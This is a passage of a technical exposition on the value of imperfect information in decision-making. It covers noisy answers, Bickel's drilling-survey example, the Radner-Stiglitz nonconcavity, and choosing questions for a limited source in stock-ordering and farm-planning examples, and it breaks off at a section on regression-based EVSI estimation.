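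How much loss a question removes can also depend on what the decider already knows. The question about the middle half removes no loss by itself, but someone who already knows which half contains the number can use it to identify the quarter. That reduces the remaining loss from 25% of the EVPI to about 6%, although the difficulty of the question is 1 in both cases. Gottwald and Braun give a similar example in which the decider wants to know whether two fair coins show different faces. The decider has to see both coins to know the answer, and seeing only one doesn't improve their guess.

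## How does value grow as answers become more accurate?

In the number-guessing example, an answer to "which half?" that is wrong one time in ten is worth 36% less than a perfect answer. The same error rate could reduce the value by more or less in another decision. But in any decision, a quasi-perfect answer with a noise share of α is worth at most 1 − α times as much as a perfect answer to the same question.

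### The 1 − α limit

A candid source gives the true cell with probability 1 − α and otherwise answers "I don't know." That answer leaves the decision unchanged, so the source is worth exactly 1 − α times as much as a perfect one. A quasi-perfect source is the same except that it names a random cell instead of answering "I don't know." This substitution is a garbling, so by the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem it can't add value.

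The limit also follows from the shape of the expected loss. Write D(P) for the expected loss of the best act when the probabilities are P. Each act's expected loss is a linear function of the probabilities, and D is the lowest of these at every point, so D is concave. The posterior after answer k mixes P and P(· given C_k), which gives

D(P_k) ≥ αD(P) + (1 − α)D(P(· given C_k)).

Averaging over the answers, with L₀, L₁ and L₂ again standing for the expected loss with no answer, the actual answer and a perfect answer,

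L₀ − L₁ ≤ (1 − α)(L₀ − L₂).

As α falls steadily from 1 to 0, each posterior moves in a straight line from the prior to the one a perfect answer would give. By concavity, the value of the answer then follows a straight line or a curve that bends upward, so each cut in the noise share is worth at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

In the launch decision, a quasi-perfect answer of "failure" lowers the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.4α. Canceling then saves 50 − 60α on average, and the company hears "failure" 60% of the time, so the answer is worth 30 − 36α. This is 18 when α is 1/3, compared with a limit of 20. When α is above 5/6, the answer can't change the decision, so its value is zero, as it was on the flat stretch found earlier for the market test.

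If the prior probability of success, p, is at least 1/3, the answer is worth a share 1 − 3pα of the EVPI until that share reaches zero. The share equals the limit only at p = 1/3, where launching and staying out are equally attractive. In general, a quasi-perfect answer reaches the limit if, for each possible answer, some act is best both under the prior and after the perfect version of that answer.

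### Squared error

When the loss is the squared error, the share is exactly (1 − α)². The best guess is the mean, and after answer k the mean is

αm + (1 − α)m_k = m + (1 − α)(m_k − m),

where m is the prior mean and m_k is the mean of cell k. The guess moves only 1 − α of the way to where a perfect answer would take it. The value of an answer is the average squared movement, so it shrinks by (1 − α)². Perevalov and Grace derive this factor for questions that divide a uniform range in two, but the argument works for any prior and any number of cells.

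| Noise share α | Limit | Launch, p = 0.4 | Launch, p = 0.6 | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The gap between the limit and the other columns is the value the decider loses because the source doesn't flag its guesses. Under squared error the gap is α(1 − α), which is largest at α = 1/2. At that point, a source that flags its guesses is worth half as much as a perfect one, and a source that doesn't is worth a quarter as much.

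### A survey with a correlation of 0.5

Many sources give a number instead of naming a cell, and analysts often describe the accuracy of such sources by a correlation. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, considers an oil company that can drill a well or do nothing. The company expects the well to be worth $10 million on average, and its uncertainty about that value follows a normal curve whose standard deviation is $20 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its result has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value.

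For a risk-neutral company, the survey is worth only about $0.83 million, while the EVPI is just under $4 million. Treating the survey as half as good as perfect information would overvalue it at about $2 million.

To find this figure, let σ be the standard deviation of the risky act's payoff, and let c be the gap between its mean and the sure payoff, measured in standard deviations. Here c is 10/20 = 0.5. Define

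N(c) = φ(c) − |c|Φ(−|c|),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−|c|) is the area under it below −|c|. Then

EVPI = σN(c)

value of a signal with correlation ρ = ρσN(c/ρ).

Perfect information changes the well's expected value by an amount with a standard deviation of σ, but for the signal that standard deviation is only ρσ. The signal is therefore worth as much as perfect information would be if the well's value had a standard deviation of ρσ instead of σ.

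At c = 0, the company is indifferent between drilling and doing nothing, and the signal is worth exactly ρ times the EVPI. Bickel credits this result to Fatti and colleagues (1987). The signal is worth a smaller fraction of the EVPI when the company favors one act more strongly.

| Gap c | Chance that the favored act is better | Share of EVPI, ρ = 0.5 | Share of EVPI, ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
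| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 21% | 82% |
| 1 | 84% | 5% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.7% | 61% |

At c = 1, perfect information would reverse the decision 16% of the time. A signal with ρ = 0.5 would reverse it only about 2% of the time, because the result has to be at least two standard deviations from its average to move the expected value far enough.

Bickel also asks whether a survey with a 25% higher correlation would be worth 25% more. By the formula above, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.625 makes the survey worth about $1.5 million, an increase of 80%. That is still less than its $2 million price. The survey would need a correlation of about 0.7 to be worth that much.

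Under squared error, a signal of this kind is worth ρ² times the EVPI because, as with quasi-perfect answers, the estimate moves ρ times as far as it would with perfect information. For a choice between two acts, Bickel suggests ρ² as a reasonable upper limit in practice on the signal's share of the EVPI. The share can exceed ρ² for someone close to indifference, and ρ² is a poor estimate of it for someone with a clear preference, as the table shows. If the chance that one act is better is above about 73%, the share is below ρ² for every imperfect signal.

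### Does caution make the survey worth buying?

Bickel extends the formula to companies with exponential utility. With a risk tolerance of $100 million, the oil company would pay $4.90 million for perfect information and $1.26 million for the survey. Both amounts are more than a risk-neutral company would pay, because risk aversion makes the well less attractive and brings the company closer to being indifferent about drilling.

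For a given c, imperfect information provides the largest share of the value of perfect information when the decider is indifferent after allowing for risk. For a risk-averse decider, this maximum share is below ρ and approaches ρ² as c grows, because a larger gap takes more caution to offset.

In the drilling example, the company becomes indifferent at a risk tolerance of $20 million, where the survey is worth 46% as much as perfect information. Bickel values the survey at $1.86 million and concludes that no attitude to risk would justify paying $2 million for it. This appears to be a mistake, because greater caution also raises the value of perfect information, to about $9.7 million by Bickel's own formula. This company should therefore pay up to $4.4 million for the survey.

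### Why information is worth most to the undecided

The peak at indifference doesn't depend on the normal curve. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) gives a short formula for any choice between two acts with a cutoff b, the probability at which they are equally good. If p is the prior probability and Q is the posterior, the value of an answer is proportional to

E|Q − b| − |p − b|.

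For the launch, the multiplier is 75. The 80% market test gives 75 × (0.28 − 0.067) = 16, as before.

As the cutoff moves toward the prior, with the source and the multiplier fixed, the second term shrinks by the full distance moved, and the first can't shrink by more than that. The value therefore never falls, and it is greatest when the cutoff reaches the prior. This is true of every source, however accurate.

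### When a little information is worth nothing

*A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Radner and Stiglitz, 1984) shows that, under conditions that look mild, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If information has a price from the start, a small purchase costs more than it is worth, so the buyer should get either a substantial amount or none.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. There are finitely many states and answers, and two conditions apply at θ = 0:

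- The probability of each answer in each state changes smoothly with θ.
- The decider has a best plan that changes continuously with θ and, at θ = 0, prescribes the same act a₀ after every answer.

A small increase in θ has two effects. It changes how often each answer occurs, and it lets the decider adjust the act to the answer. The second effect is negligible at first because a₀ is already the best act under the prior, so small adjustments gain almost nothing. The first effect is

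Σ_s P(s) V(a₀, s) Σ_r q′(r given s),

where q′ is the rate at which an answer's probability changes with θ. In each state the probabilities of the answers always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0, and the whole expression is zero. Changing the frequency of answers doesn't matter while every answer leads to the same act.

For example, under squared error with a quasi-perfect answer, reducing α from 1 to 0.99 gains only 0.01% of the perfect answer's value, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0 gains about 2%.

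Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and answers, which most economic models of buying information need. They also replace the second condition, which mixes facts about the source with facts about the decider, with two separate ones: the acts form a continuous range with a single best act for any beliefs, and each possible posterior approaches the prior as θ goes to zero.

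### Cases that escape the result

Someone who is indifferent between choices can gain from even a slightly informative answer. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, two states are equally likely, and a bet gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. The decider chooses how much of the bet to take, from none to all. One answer has a probability of 1/2 in the losing state and 1/2 − θ in the winning state. The best plan is to take none of the bet after that answer and all of it after the other answer. This plan has an expected payoff of θ/2. The value grows in proportion to θ from the start because even a tiny change in belief moves the best choice between none of the bet and all of it.

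Rare but decisive news is also an exception. If a small θ means a small chance of learning the state for certain, the posterior after that news doesn't approach the prior as θ shrinks. The candid source works this way. With α = 0.99, it is worth 0.3 to the company deciding on its launch, while a quasi-perfect source with the same α is worth nothing.

A third exception concerns how fast information accumulates. Suppose a decider observes θs + noise, where s is the state and the noise is normal. Chade and Schlee show that the theorem then applies if the condition on the decider holds. If the observation is √θ·s + noise instead, the theorem doesn't apply, because √θ has infinite slope at θ = 0. Under squared error, the value is roughly proportional to θ² in the first case and to θ in the second.

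The second form describes repeated sampling, with θ as the number of observations. Chade and Schlee tentatively consider it reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality. They find it less suitable for a firm that learns about demand by changing its price, because a small price change hardly separates the effect of demand from the noise.

De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give a condition that depends only on the information source. If the average distance between posterior and prior shrinks faster than the amount of information, θ, as θ approaches zero, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every decision-maker. Otherwise, it has positive marginal value for at least one.

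### Confident, undecided and flexible deciders

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, bring these cases together by asking how the best act responds to a small change in belief. In their example, someone can leave a possession uninsured or buy any amount of cover, with a fixed fee for having a policy. A small piece of news is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of a loss by ε.

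An owner who thinks a loss is unlikely and doesn't insure won't buy a policy even after bad news, so the news is worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner call this owner confident. An undecided owner, who is indifferent between no policy and a sizeable one, gains an amount proportional to ε. A flexible owner already has a policy and will adjust the cover slightly. Both the adjustment and the benefit from each unit of it are proportional to ε, so the gain is proportional to ε².

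They then consider someone who briefly watches one of two processes. The first is a gauge that drifts up or stays level depending on the state, with constant random jitter. The second produces a distinct event, such as a breakdown, more often in one state than in the other.

| Decider | Value of news that moves the belief by ε | First moments of watching a jittery gauge | First moments of waiting for a rare event |
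| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Zero | Zero marginal value | Positive if one event would change the decision, otherwise zero |
| Undecided | Proportional to ε | Infinite marginal value | Positive |
| Flexible | Proportional to ε² | Positive | Positive |

Watching the gauge shifts beliefs by about the square root of the time spent watching. Over very short times, the square root is much larger than the time itself, which explains why the marginal value is infinite for someone who is undecided. A rare event is unlikely in any short period but shifts beliefs a lot when it happens, so even someone confident in their choice can benefit from the first moment of waiting.

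### Does the result depend on how we measure information?

Chade and Schlee prove that measuring the theorem's amount θ in different units does not remove the problem if the first small amount has a positive marginal cost in the original units. Relabeling the amounts changes neither the cost of a purchase nor its value, so small purchases still lose money.

However, choosing a different kind of source can help. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by a quantity such as the expected fall in entropy and assumes that the decider gets the most useful source with that amount. Under this assumption, the first unit of information always has a positive value, and later units never add more than earlier ones. In the proof, someone tosses a coin to choose between a small source and a large one. On average, they get the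 midpoint of the two amounts and the midpoint of the two values, so the best source with that midpoint amount must be worth at least as much.

For the launch, the most useful small source rarely reports anything. When it does, it lowers the probability of success from 0.4 to about 0.27, just far enough below 1/3 to make canceling worthwhile. Its value is about 180 per bit, compared with 31 per bit for certain knowledge of the outcome. Whitmeyer shows that if the decider instead gets the least useful source of each size, the first small amount of information is worthless at almost every prior, provided there are finitely many acts.

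### How much information will people buy?

Suppose the risk-neutral oil company can buy any amount of surveying, including part of a survey, and separate surveys have independent errors. One full survey still has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value.

| Surveys bought | Correlation | Value ($ million) | Value per survey ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
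| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.30 | 0.58 |

The value per survey peaks at about $0.84 million, when the company buys slightly more than one survey. If the price per survey is above that, the company should buy none. If the price drops just below it, the company should go straight from none to slightly more than one.

Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, find the same pattern in a two-state model where the buyer chooses the sample size. The marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price rises, demand shrinks and then suddenly drops to zero. They calculate that the smallest worthwhile purchase costs, on average, more than 2.5% of the amount at stake.

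The later fall in marginal value is fairly general. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) studies repeated independent observations with finitely many states and acts. Chade and Schlee report that Moscarini and Smith prove that, beyond some sample size, each further observation adds less value than the one before, so demand behaves normally when information is cheap. The restriction to finitely many acts matters, since Chade and Schlee construct a decision with unlimited payoffs in which the value of sampling grows exponentially with sample size.

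With increasing returns, someone who isn't indifferent may also buy more information if they expect to receive some for free later, according to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023). The oil company would gain only $0.08 million from a quarter of a survey alone. If it expected another quarter for free before deciding, buying the first quarter would raise the total value from $0.08 million to $0.33 million, a gain of $0.25 million.

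## Which question should a source of limited ability be asked?

The oil company could get a more accurate answer by buying more surveys. Someone whose only source has a limited capacity can't, but can still choose what to ask. A coarse question may get a reliable answer that hardly helps with the decision, while a detailed one may get an answer too noisy to use. Perevalov and Grace start by comparing each question's difficulty with the expected loss that would remain after a perfect answer.

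### The efficient frontier

Suppose a number is 1, 9 or 10, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The decider guesses it and again loses the square of the error, so the EVPI is the variance, 18.45. If all three numbers are equally hard for the source, the difficulty of a question is its entropy. There are four questions to choose from.

| Question | Difficulty | Share of EVPI left by a perfect answer |
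| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it 9? | 0.47 | 88% |
| Is it 10? | 0.88 | 30% |
| Is it 1? | 0.97 | 0.4% |
| Which number is it? | 1.30 | 0% |

A question is on the efficient frontier if no other question of equal or lower difficulty would leave a smaller expected loss after a perfect answer. All four questions here are on the frontier, because each is harder than the one above it and leaves less loss. In the earlier example of a number between 0 and a, the question about alternating quarters is not on the frontier, because it leaves a loss of 81% of the EVPI, while the equally difficult "which half?" leaves 25%.

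Perevalov and Grace find the frontier by setting a limit γ on difficulty, finding the smallest possible loss within that limit, and repeating this for every γ. They search over plans, each of which consists of a question and an act x_j for each of its cells:

minimize Σ_j P(C_j) Σ_s P(s given C_j) L(x_j, s)

subject to G ≤ γ.

The search only needs to consider the best act for each cell. To prove this, we can start with any plan and replace x_j with z_j, the best act for someone who knows that the true state is in cell C_j. Since z_j has the lowest expected loss in that cell, the term for C_j can't rise. The other terms don't contain x_j, so they stay the same. The difficulty also stays the same, because it depends on the cells and not on the acts. Repeating this step for every cell gives a plan with the same question and at most the same loss.

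If x_j was worse than z_j in a cell with positive probability, the loss strictly falls, so the original plan was not on the frontier. Apart from ties, each question has only one plan that could be on the frontier, so we only need to search over questions.

### What does the frontier look like?

For a number between 0 and a, with every value equally likely, engineers have studied the same problem as quantizer design. A quantizer rounds a continuous signal to one of a limited number of levels. Each level represents a cell of possible signals, and the entropy of the cells determines roughly how many bits it takes to store the result. The frontier problem for a source that finds every state equally hard is to choose the cells that minimize the average squared error, with a limit on entropy.

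Perevalov and Grace call it obvious that the best cells for this example are unbroken intervals. In *On the structure of entropy-constrained scalar quantizers*, György and Linder (2001) proved this for continuous quantities and a wide class of loss functions. They showed that any quantizer with finitely many cells can be replaced by one with interval cells that has the same entropy and no more loss.

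A cell that covers a share w of the range has a variance of w²a²/12, and the number falls in it with probability w. A perfect answer therefore leaves a share Σ w_j³ of the EVPI unrealized. *Optimal Entropy-Constrained Scalar Quantization of a Uniform Source*, by György and Linder, gives the best shares for a uniform distribution. For a difficulty limit of γ, the best number of cells is 2^γ, rounded up, and all the cells have the same length except one, which may be shorter.

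| Difficulty limit | Best division of the range | Share of EVPI left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53 | 12%, 88% | 68% |
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 41%, 41%, 18% | 14.4% |
| 2 | Four quarters | 6.3% |

Splitting the range in half and then splitting one of the halves also gives a question with a difficulty of 1.5, but it leaves 15.6% of the EVPI uncaptured, so it lies slightly above the frontier.

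Intervals aren't always best when there are only a few possible states. In *On the Structure of Optimal Entropy-Constrained Scalar Quantizers*, György and Linder (2002) point to a simple discrete case where the best cells are disconnected at some levels of entropy. The same is true of the number that is 1, 9 or 10. If the difficulty limit is 0.5, the only question available is "Is it 9?", which puts 1 and 10 in the same cell.

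The frontier also depends on what the source knows. Suppose a source knows more about low numbers, with a difficulty weight that rises linearly from 0 at the bottom of the range to 2 at the top. Asking whether the number is in the lowest 12% of the range has a difficulty of 0.23, compared with 0.83 for the highest 12%, although perfect answers to the two questions are equally useful. With a difficulty limit of 0.53, the decider can ask whether the number is in the lowest 26%. A perfect answer leaves 43% of the EVPI still to be gained, compared with 68% for the source that finds every number equally hard.

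### The full problem

The frontier describes perfect answers, but the source may not be able to give them. Perevalov and Grace's full problem uses the source model h, which gives the depth of an answer from the difficulty of the question. With quasi-perfect answers, it is

minimize L₁(C, α) over all questions C

subject to Y(C, α) = h(G(C)).

Here L₁ is the expected loss after the actual answer, as before. For each question, the decider would

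1. calculate the difficulty G from the cells and the source's difficulty weights
2. use the source model to find the depth of the answer
3. find the noise share α that gives this depth
4. calculate the expected loss that remains.

The best question is the one that leaves the smallest loss.

The third step relies on the assumption that answers are quasi-perfect, because depth alone doesn't determine an answer's value. The quasi-perfect answer to "which half?" with α = 0.2 has a depth of 0.53 and removes 48% of the EVPI. A candid source that knows the half 53% of the time supplies the same depth but removes only 40% of the EVPI.

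In this problem, the decider chooses the question but cannot choose the source's pattern of errors. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) describes newer economic models in which the decider can choose almost any pattern of errors, at a cost that depends on how informative the answers are. Much of this work measures the cost by mutual information, largely because that makes the models easier to solve.

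### Why ask a question the source can't answer perfectly?

In the simple capacity model, a source answers questions perfectly up to its capacity. It also answers harder questions, with a depth equal to its capacity, and those answers can be worth more than its answer to the frontier question whose difficulty equals the capacity. Perevalov and Grace conclude that the frontier solves the full problem and that the decider should ask that frontier question. This would be right if the source refused to answer anything harder.

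An appendix to the same paper notes this possibility for the number-guessing example. The table shows the results for a capacity of 0.53, assuming every number is equally hard for the source.

| Division of the range | Difficulty | Noise share α | Share of EVPI removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12%, 88% | 0.53 | 0 | 32% |
| 20%, 80% | 0.72 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 30%, 70% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 44% |
| Halves | 1 | 0.20 | 48% |
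| Thirds | 1.58 | 0.37 | 35% |
| Quarters | 2 | 0.46 | 28% |

All six answers have the same depth. The source can say with certainty whether the number is in the lowest 12% of the range, but the decider does better to ask which half it is in, even though one answer in ten will be wrong. Even the candid source, which removes 40%, does better with "which half?" than with the 12% question. Questions about thirds and quarters are too hard for this source, because the harm from the extra noise outweighs the benefit of the extra detail.

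A harder question can be the better choice because the last small gain in certainty takes a lot of depth. For "which half?", allowing a noise share of 1% reduces the depth by 4.5% but the value by only 2%. Allowing 0.1% reduces the depth by 0.6% and the value by 0.2%. As the noise share α approaches zero, the depth given up is roughly proportional to α log 1/α, while the value lost is at most proportional to α, so the value lost per unit of depth given up falls.

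Suppose the source is just able to answer one frontier question perfectly, and another frontier question is harder by a small amount δ. If the frontier is falling steadily at this point, a perfect answer to the harder question would reduce the loss by a further amount proportional to δ. The source can't answer it perfectly, but the noise share it needs shrinks faster than δ. So for a small enough δ, the gain from asking the harder question is larger than the loss added by the errors.

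The argument fails where the frontier is locally flat. With a capacity of 1, the source can always name the correct half, which removes 75% of the EVPI. The next questions on the frontier add a tiny third cell, which increases the difficulty much faster than it reduces the loss. Asking which third is correct would remove only 63%, and asking which quarter would remove 52%.

When there are few possible questions, the choice among them can matter much more. Suppose the number is 1, 9 or 10 and the source has a capacity of 0.9. The source can say without error whether the number is 10, which leaves 30% of the EVPI. If the decider instead asks whether the number is 1, the noise share is about 0.02 and the answer leaves only 4%. Asking for the exact number raises the noise share to about 0.12 and leaves 23%.

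These comparisons assume that the source's depth doesn't fall when a question exceeds its capacity. If it does, the decider has a reason to choose a question closer to the frontier question at capacity.

### Ordering stock

Perevalov and Grace apply the full problem to a company that must order stock before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Each unit costs 1 to order in advance. If demand exceeds the order, the company has to buy the missing units at 1.5 each. If demand falls short, it pays 0.1 to store each unsold unit. For an order x and demand s, the total cost is

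x + 1.5 × max(s − x, 0) + 0.1 × max(x − s, 0).

(The published formula swaps the shortage and storage terms. Taken literally, it would make ordering nothing the best choice whatever the demand, so information would be worthless. The paper's best order and EVPI match the formula above.)

A company that knew the demand would order exactly that amount. Compared with this, each missing unit costs an extra 0.5, and each unsold unit wastes 1.1. The company should therefore keep raising its order until

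0.5 × P(demand is higher) = 1.1 × P(demand is lower).

The two sides are equal when the probability that demand is lower is 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.3125, so the best order is 31.25 units. Its expected loss, which is the EVPI, is

(0.5 × 68.75² + 1.1 × 31.25²) / 200 ≈ 17.19.

If the company learns which interval contains demand, its expected loss is proportional to that interval's length. The expected loss remaining after a perfect answer is therefore a share Σ w_j² of the EVPI, instead of the Σ w_j³ in the number-guessing example.

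The company can consult one of two sources, each with a capacity of 0.2. One is a generalist who finds every level of demand equally hard. The other is a specialist who knows more about low demand, with a difficulty weight that rises from 0 when demand is 0 to 2 when demand is 100. Both follow the linear source model with a slope of 0.8, so their answers have a depth of 0.2 whenever the difficulty is at least 0.25.

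To keep the example simple, Perevalov and Grace consider only questions about whether demand is above or below some cutoff. For each cutoff, they plot the remaining loss against the depth of the answer as α varies, and pick the cutoff with the lowest loss at a depth of 0.2.

For the generalist, they report a best cutoff of 25, a noise share of 0.56 and a remaining loss of 15.48. These figures don't agree with their formulas. A noise share of 0.56 gives a depth of only 0.13, which leaves part of the generalist's capacity unused. A depth of 0.2 requires a noise share of about 0.45, which leaves a loss of 14.55. The best cutoff is also higher, at about 35, which leaves a loss of 14.40.

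For the specialist, the published best cutoff of 21 and remaining loss of 13.27 are correct, although the noise share should be about 0.23 instead of the printed 0.21. The specialist is still the better source to consult, but its advantage over the generalist is about 1.1, half of what the published figures imply.

| Source | Question | Difficulty | Noise share α | Remaining loss | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
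| Generalist | Is demand below 35? | 0.93 | 0.48 | 14.40 | 16% |
| Generalist | Is demand below 21? | 0.74 | 0.43 | 14.69 | 15% |
| Generalist | Is demand above 79? | 0.74 | 0.43 | 15.84 | 8% |
| Specialist | Is demand below 21? | 0.42 | 0.23 | 13.27 | 23% |
| Specialist | Is demand above 79? | 1.06 | 0.54 | 16.46 | 4% |

The best question for each source has a difficulty well above the source's capacity. If the generalist could give perfect answers to questions with a difficulty of 0.2, it could say only whether demand was in the lowest 3% of the range. That would leave a loss of about 16.1, so a noisy answer about a cutoff of 35 is much more useful.

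The specialist is better than the generalist only if the company asks about low demand. When the specialist reports that demand is below 21, it is wrong 18% of the time, and the company cuts its order to 8 units. When it reports that demand is above 79, it is wrong 43% of the time. The company would order about 86 units if it trusted this report completely, but because of the high error rate, it orders only 58.

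### Can the company choose from the frontier alone?

In a later paper, Perevalov and Grace take candidate questions from the frontier and compare the losses that would remain after imperfect answers. This gives an approximate solution, but the stock example shows how it can go wrong.

For the generalist, "below 21?" and "above 79?" are equally difficult, and a perfect answer to either would remove 33% of the EVPI, so they rank equally on the frontier. With the generalist's actual answers, though, "below 21?" removes almost twice as much loss, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If the company wrongly believes that demand is high, it may lose 1.1 on each of many unsold units. If it wrongly believes that demand is low, it has to buy the missing units late, at an extra cost of only 0.5 each. It can therefore act more boldly on a noisy report of low demand than on an equally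 noisy report of high demand.

A slight change in the prior could make "above 79?" a little easier and, with a perfect answer, a little more useful. "Below 21?" would then drop off the frontier, even though it would still be a much better question to ask the generalist. To avoid missing such questions, the company would also have to consider questions just above the frontier.

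## How are good questions found when there are many possibilities?

When the unknown number was 1, 9 or 10, there were only four questions to compare. With ten states, there are 115,975 ways to divide them into cells, and all but one of these is a question. (The exception puts every state in a single cell, so it asks nothing.) If B_n is the number of ways to divide n states, then

B_{n+1} = Σ_k C(n, k) B_k, with B_0 = 1.

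To see why, pick one of the n + 1 states and let k be the number of states outside its cell. There are C(n, k) ways to choose those k states and B_k ways to divide them. For 25 states, the total over all k is more than four billion billion questions, so nobody can find the efficient frontier by checking every one.

### Grouping states around representatives

Perevalov and Grace borrow a technique called scenario reduction, which analysts use to shrink large planning problems. It replaces a long list of states, or scenarios, with a few representative ones. Their method for finding questions has five steps:

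1. Choose the number of cells, r.
2. Define a distance d(s, t) between states, such that no act's payoff differs between s and t by more than K × d(s, t), for some constant K.
3. Choose r states as representatives, making the average distance from a state to its nearest representative as small as possible.
4. Put each state in a cell with its nearest representative. These cells are the question.
5. Find the best act for each cell.

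If t(s) is the representative of state s, the expected loss after a perfect answer to this question satisfies

L₂ ≤ 2K Σ_s P(s) d(s, t(s)).

In words, the remaining loss is at most 2K times the average distance between a state and its representative. Perevalov and Grace prove this with the theory of distances between probability distributions, but a shorter argument also works. Suppose the decider learns the cell and chooses the best act for its representative, t. If the true state is s, that act's payoff may be up to K × d(s, t) lower than it would be in t. The best payoff in s may also be up to K × d(s, t) higher than the best in t. The loss is therefore at most 2K × d(s, t), and choosing the best act for the whole cell instead cannot raise the average loss.

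In the example where the number is 1, 9 or 10, we can set K to 1 and let the distance between two numbers be the largest difference in their payoffs for any guess from 1 to 10. Then 9 and 10 are 17 apart, while 1 is 80 from 9 and 81 from 10. The best two representatives are 1 and 10, because the only state left over is 9, which has a probability of 0.1 and is close to 10. The resulting question is "Is it 1?", which is the best two-cell question for this decision if difficulty is not a constraint. The bound is 2 × 0.1 × 17 = 3.4, but the actual remaining loss is only 0.075.

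The bound guarantees that a question with tightly grouped cells leaves little loss, but it ignores difficulty, so the question may not be on the frontier. Another question might leave the same loss and be much easier for the source to answer.

### Which steps are heuristic?

Finding the best set of representatives is a hard combinatorial problem, so Perevalov and Grace use a greedy shortcut. They start with the best single representative, then repeatedly add the state that helps most given those already chosen. The final set is not guaranteed to be the best one.

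The method also gives only one question for each value of r, which leaves large gaps in the frontier where questions are easy. To fill them, Perevalov and Grace start with several cells and try every way of merging them. Five cells can merge in 51 ways, which is quick to check. Ten cells can merge in 115,974 ways, so they first reduce the number of cells with another shortcut. They set aside the cell whose representative is farthest on average from the others, repeat this a few times, and merge the remaining cells into one.

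None of these steps uses the source's difficulty weights. Small cells in regions with high weights make a question difficult, so Perevalov and Grace suggest shrinking the distances between states in those regions, which makes the states there tend to share a cell. They leave the amount of shrinking to trial and error.

### Planning a farm

Perevalov and Grace apply the method to a textbook problem about a farmer with 500 acres to divide between wheat, corn and sugar beets. The farmer needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn for cattle feed, and can buy any shortfall or sell any surplus. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and $10 a ton beyond it. The yields of wheat and beets are uncertain and independent, and each can take five values, so there are 25 states.

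Without further information, the best plan is 170 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 250 of beets, with an expected profit of about $107,400. The EVPI is about $8,450. The farmer can consult a source with a capacity of 0.2, modeled as in the stock-ordering example.

| Source | Remaining loss | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds every state equally hard | about $7,250 | 14% |
| Knows more about low yields | about $6,900 | 18% |

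For each source, Perevalov and Grace compared three two-cell questions from their approximate frontier the same way they compared cutoffs for the stock order.

Asking the first source whether the beet yield will be average gives almost exactly the published figure of $7,250. The farmer is planting 250 acres of beets, but at the average yield of 20 tons per acre, filling the quota takes 300. If the yield is average, moving another 50 acres from wheat to beets gains $185 per acre. But if the yield is high, the extra beets exceed the quota and sell for very little, so under the prior the move has an expected loss of about $41 per acre. An answer of "average" with a noise share of 0.465 changes that expected loss to an expected gain of about $80 per acre. The farmer hears this answer 30% of the time, so it is worth about 0.3 × 50 × 80 = $1,200.

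This question puts the lowest and highest beet yields in the same cell. The merging step matters because grouping states around two representatives can't produce such a cell.

The farmer could reduce the loss below the published figure by asking whether either of two outcomes will occur, an average yield for beets or a below-average yield for both crops. Beets are also the better use of the 50 acres when both crops do badly, and the noisy answer leaves a loss of about $7,080.

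The source in this example is invented, and later applications or tests of the method are hard to find.

### Estimating the value of a study by simulation

The value of an answer may be hard to calculate even for a single question. In health economics, the decision is often which treatment to fund, and the answer would be the data from a clinical trial. The payoff is the net benefit, the money value of the health gained minus the cost. Analysts usually calculate the net benefit with a computer model that has many uncertain inputs, so the EVSI has no simple formula.

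The standard approach is nested simulation:

1. Draw a set of inputs from the prior and simulate the data that the trial would produce if they were true.
2. Draw many new sets of inputs from the posterior given those data, and run the model on each.
3. Average the net benefit of each treatment over these runs, and record the highest average.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, average the recorded values, and subtract the expected net benefit of deciding now.

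Simulating 10,000 trials with 100 posterior draws for each takes a million model runs. Some models simulate thousands of patients in every run, and the posterior may need its own lengthy simulation. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, report that such difficulties had limited EVSI analyses to a few published examples.

Using fewer posterior draws saves time but introduces errors. The treatment with the highest average in step 3 may rank first by chance, so the estimate tends to be too high.

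In a related calculation, a million draws gave unreliable results. *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* looks for the values of a model's input at which the best treatment changes. For comparison, it includes a nested simulation with 10,000 outer draws for each input and 100 inner draws for each outer draw. One input had two such thresholds. In 20 attempts, the nested simulation found both thresholds four times, only one 13 times and neither twice, and it incorrectly reported three once.

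### Replacing the inner loop with a regression

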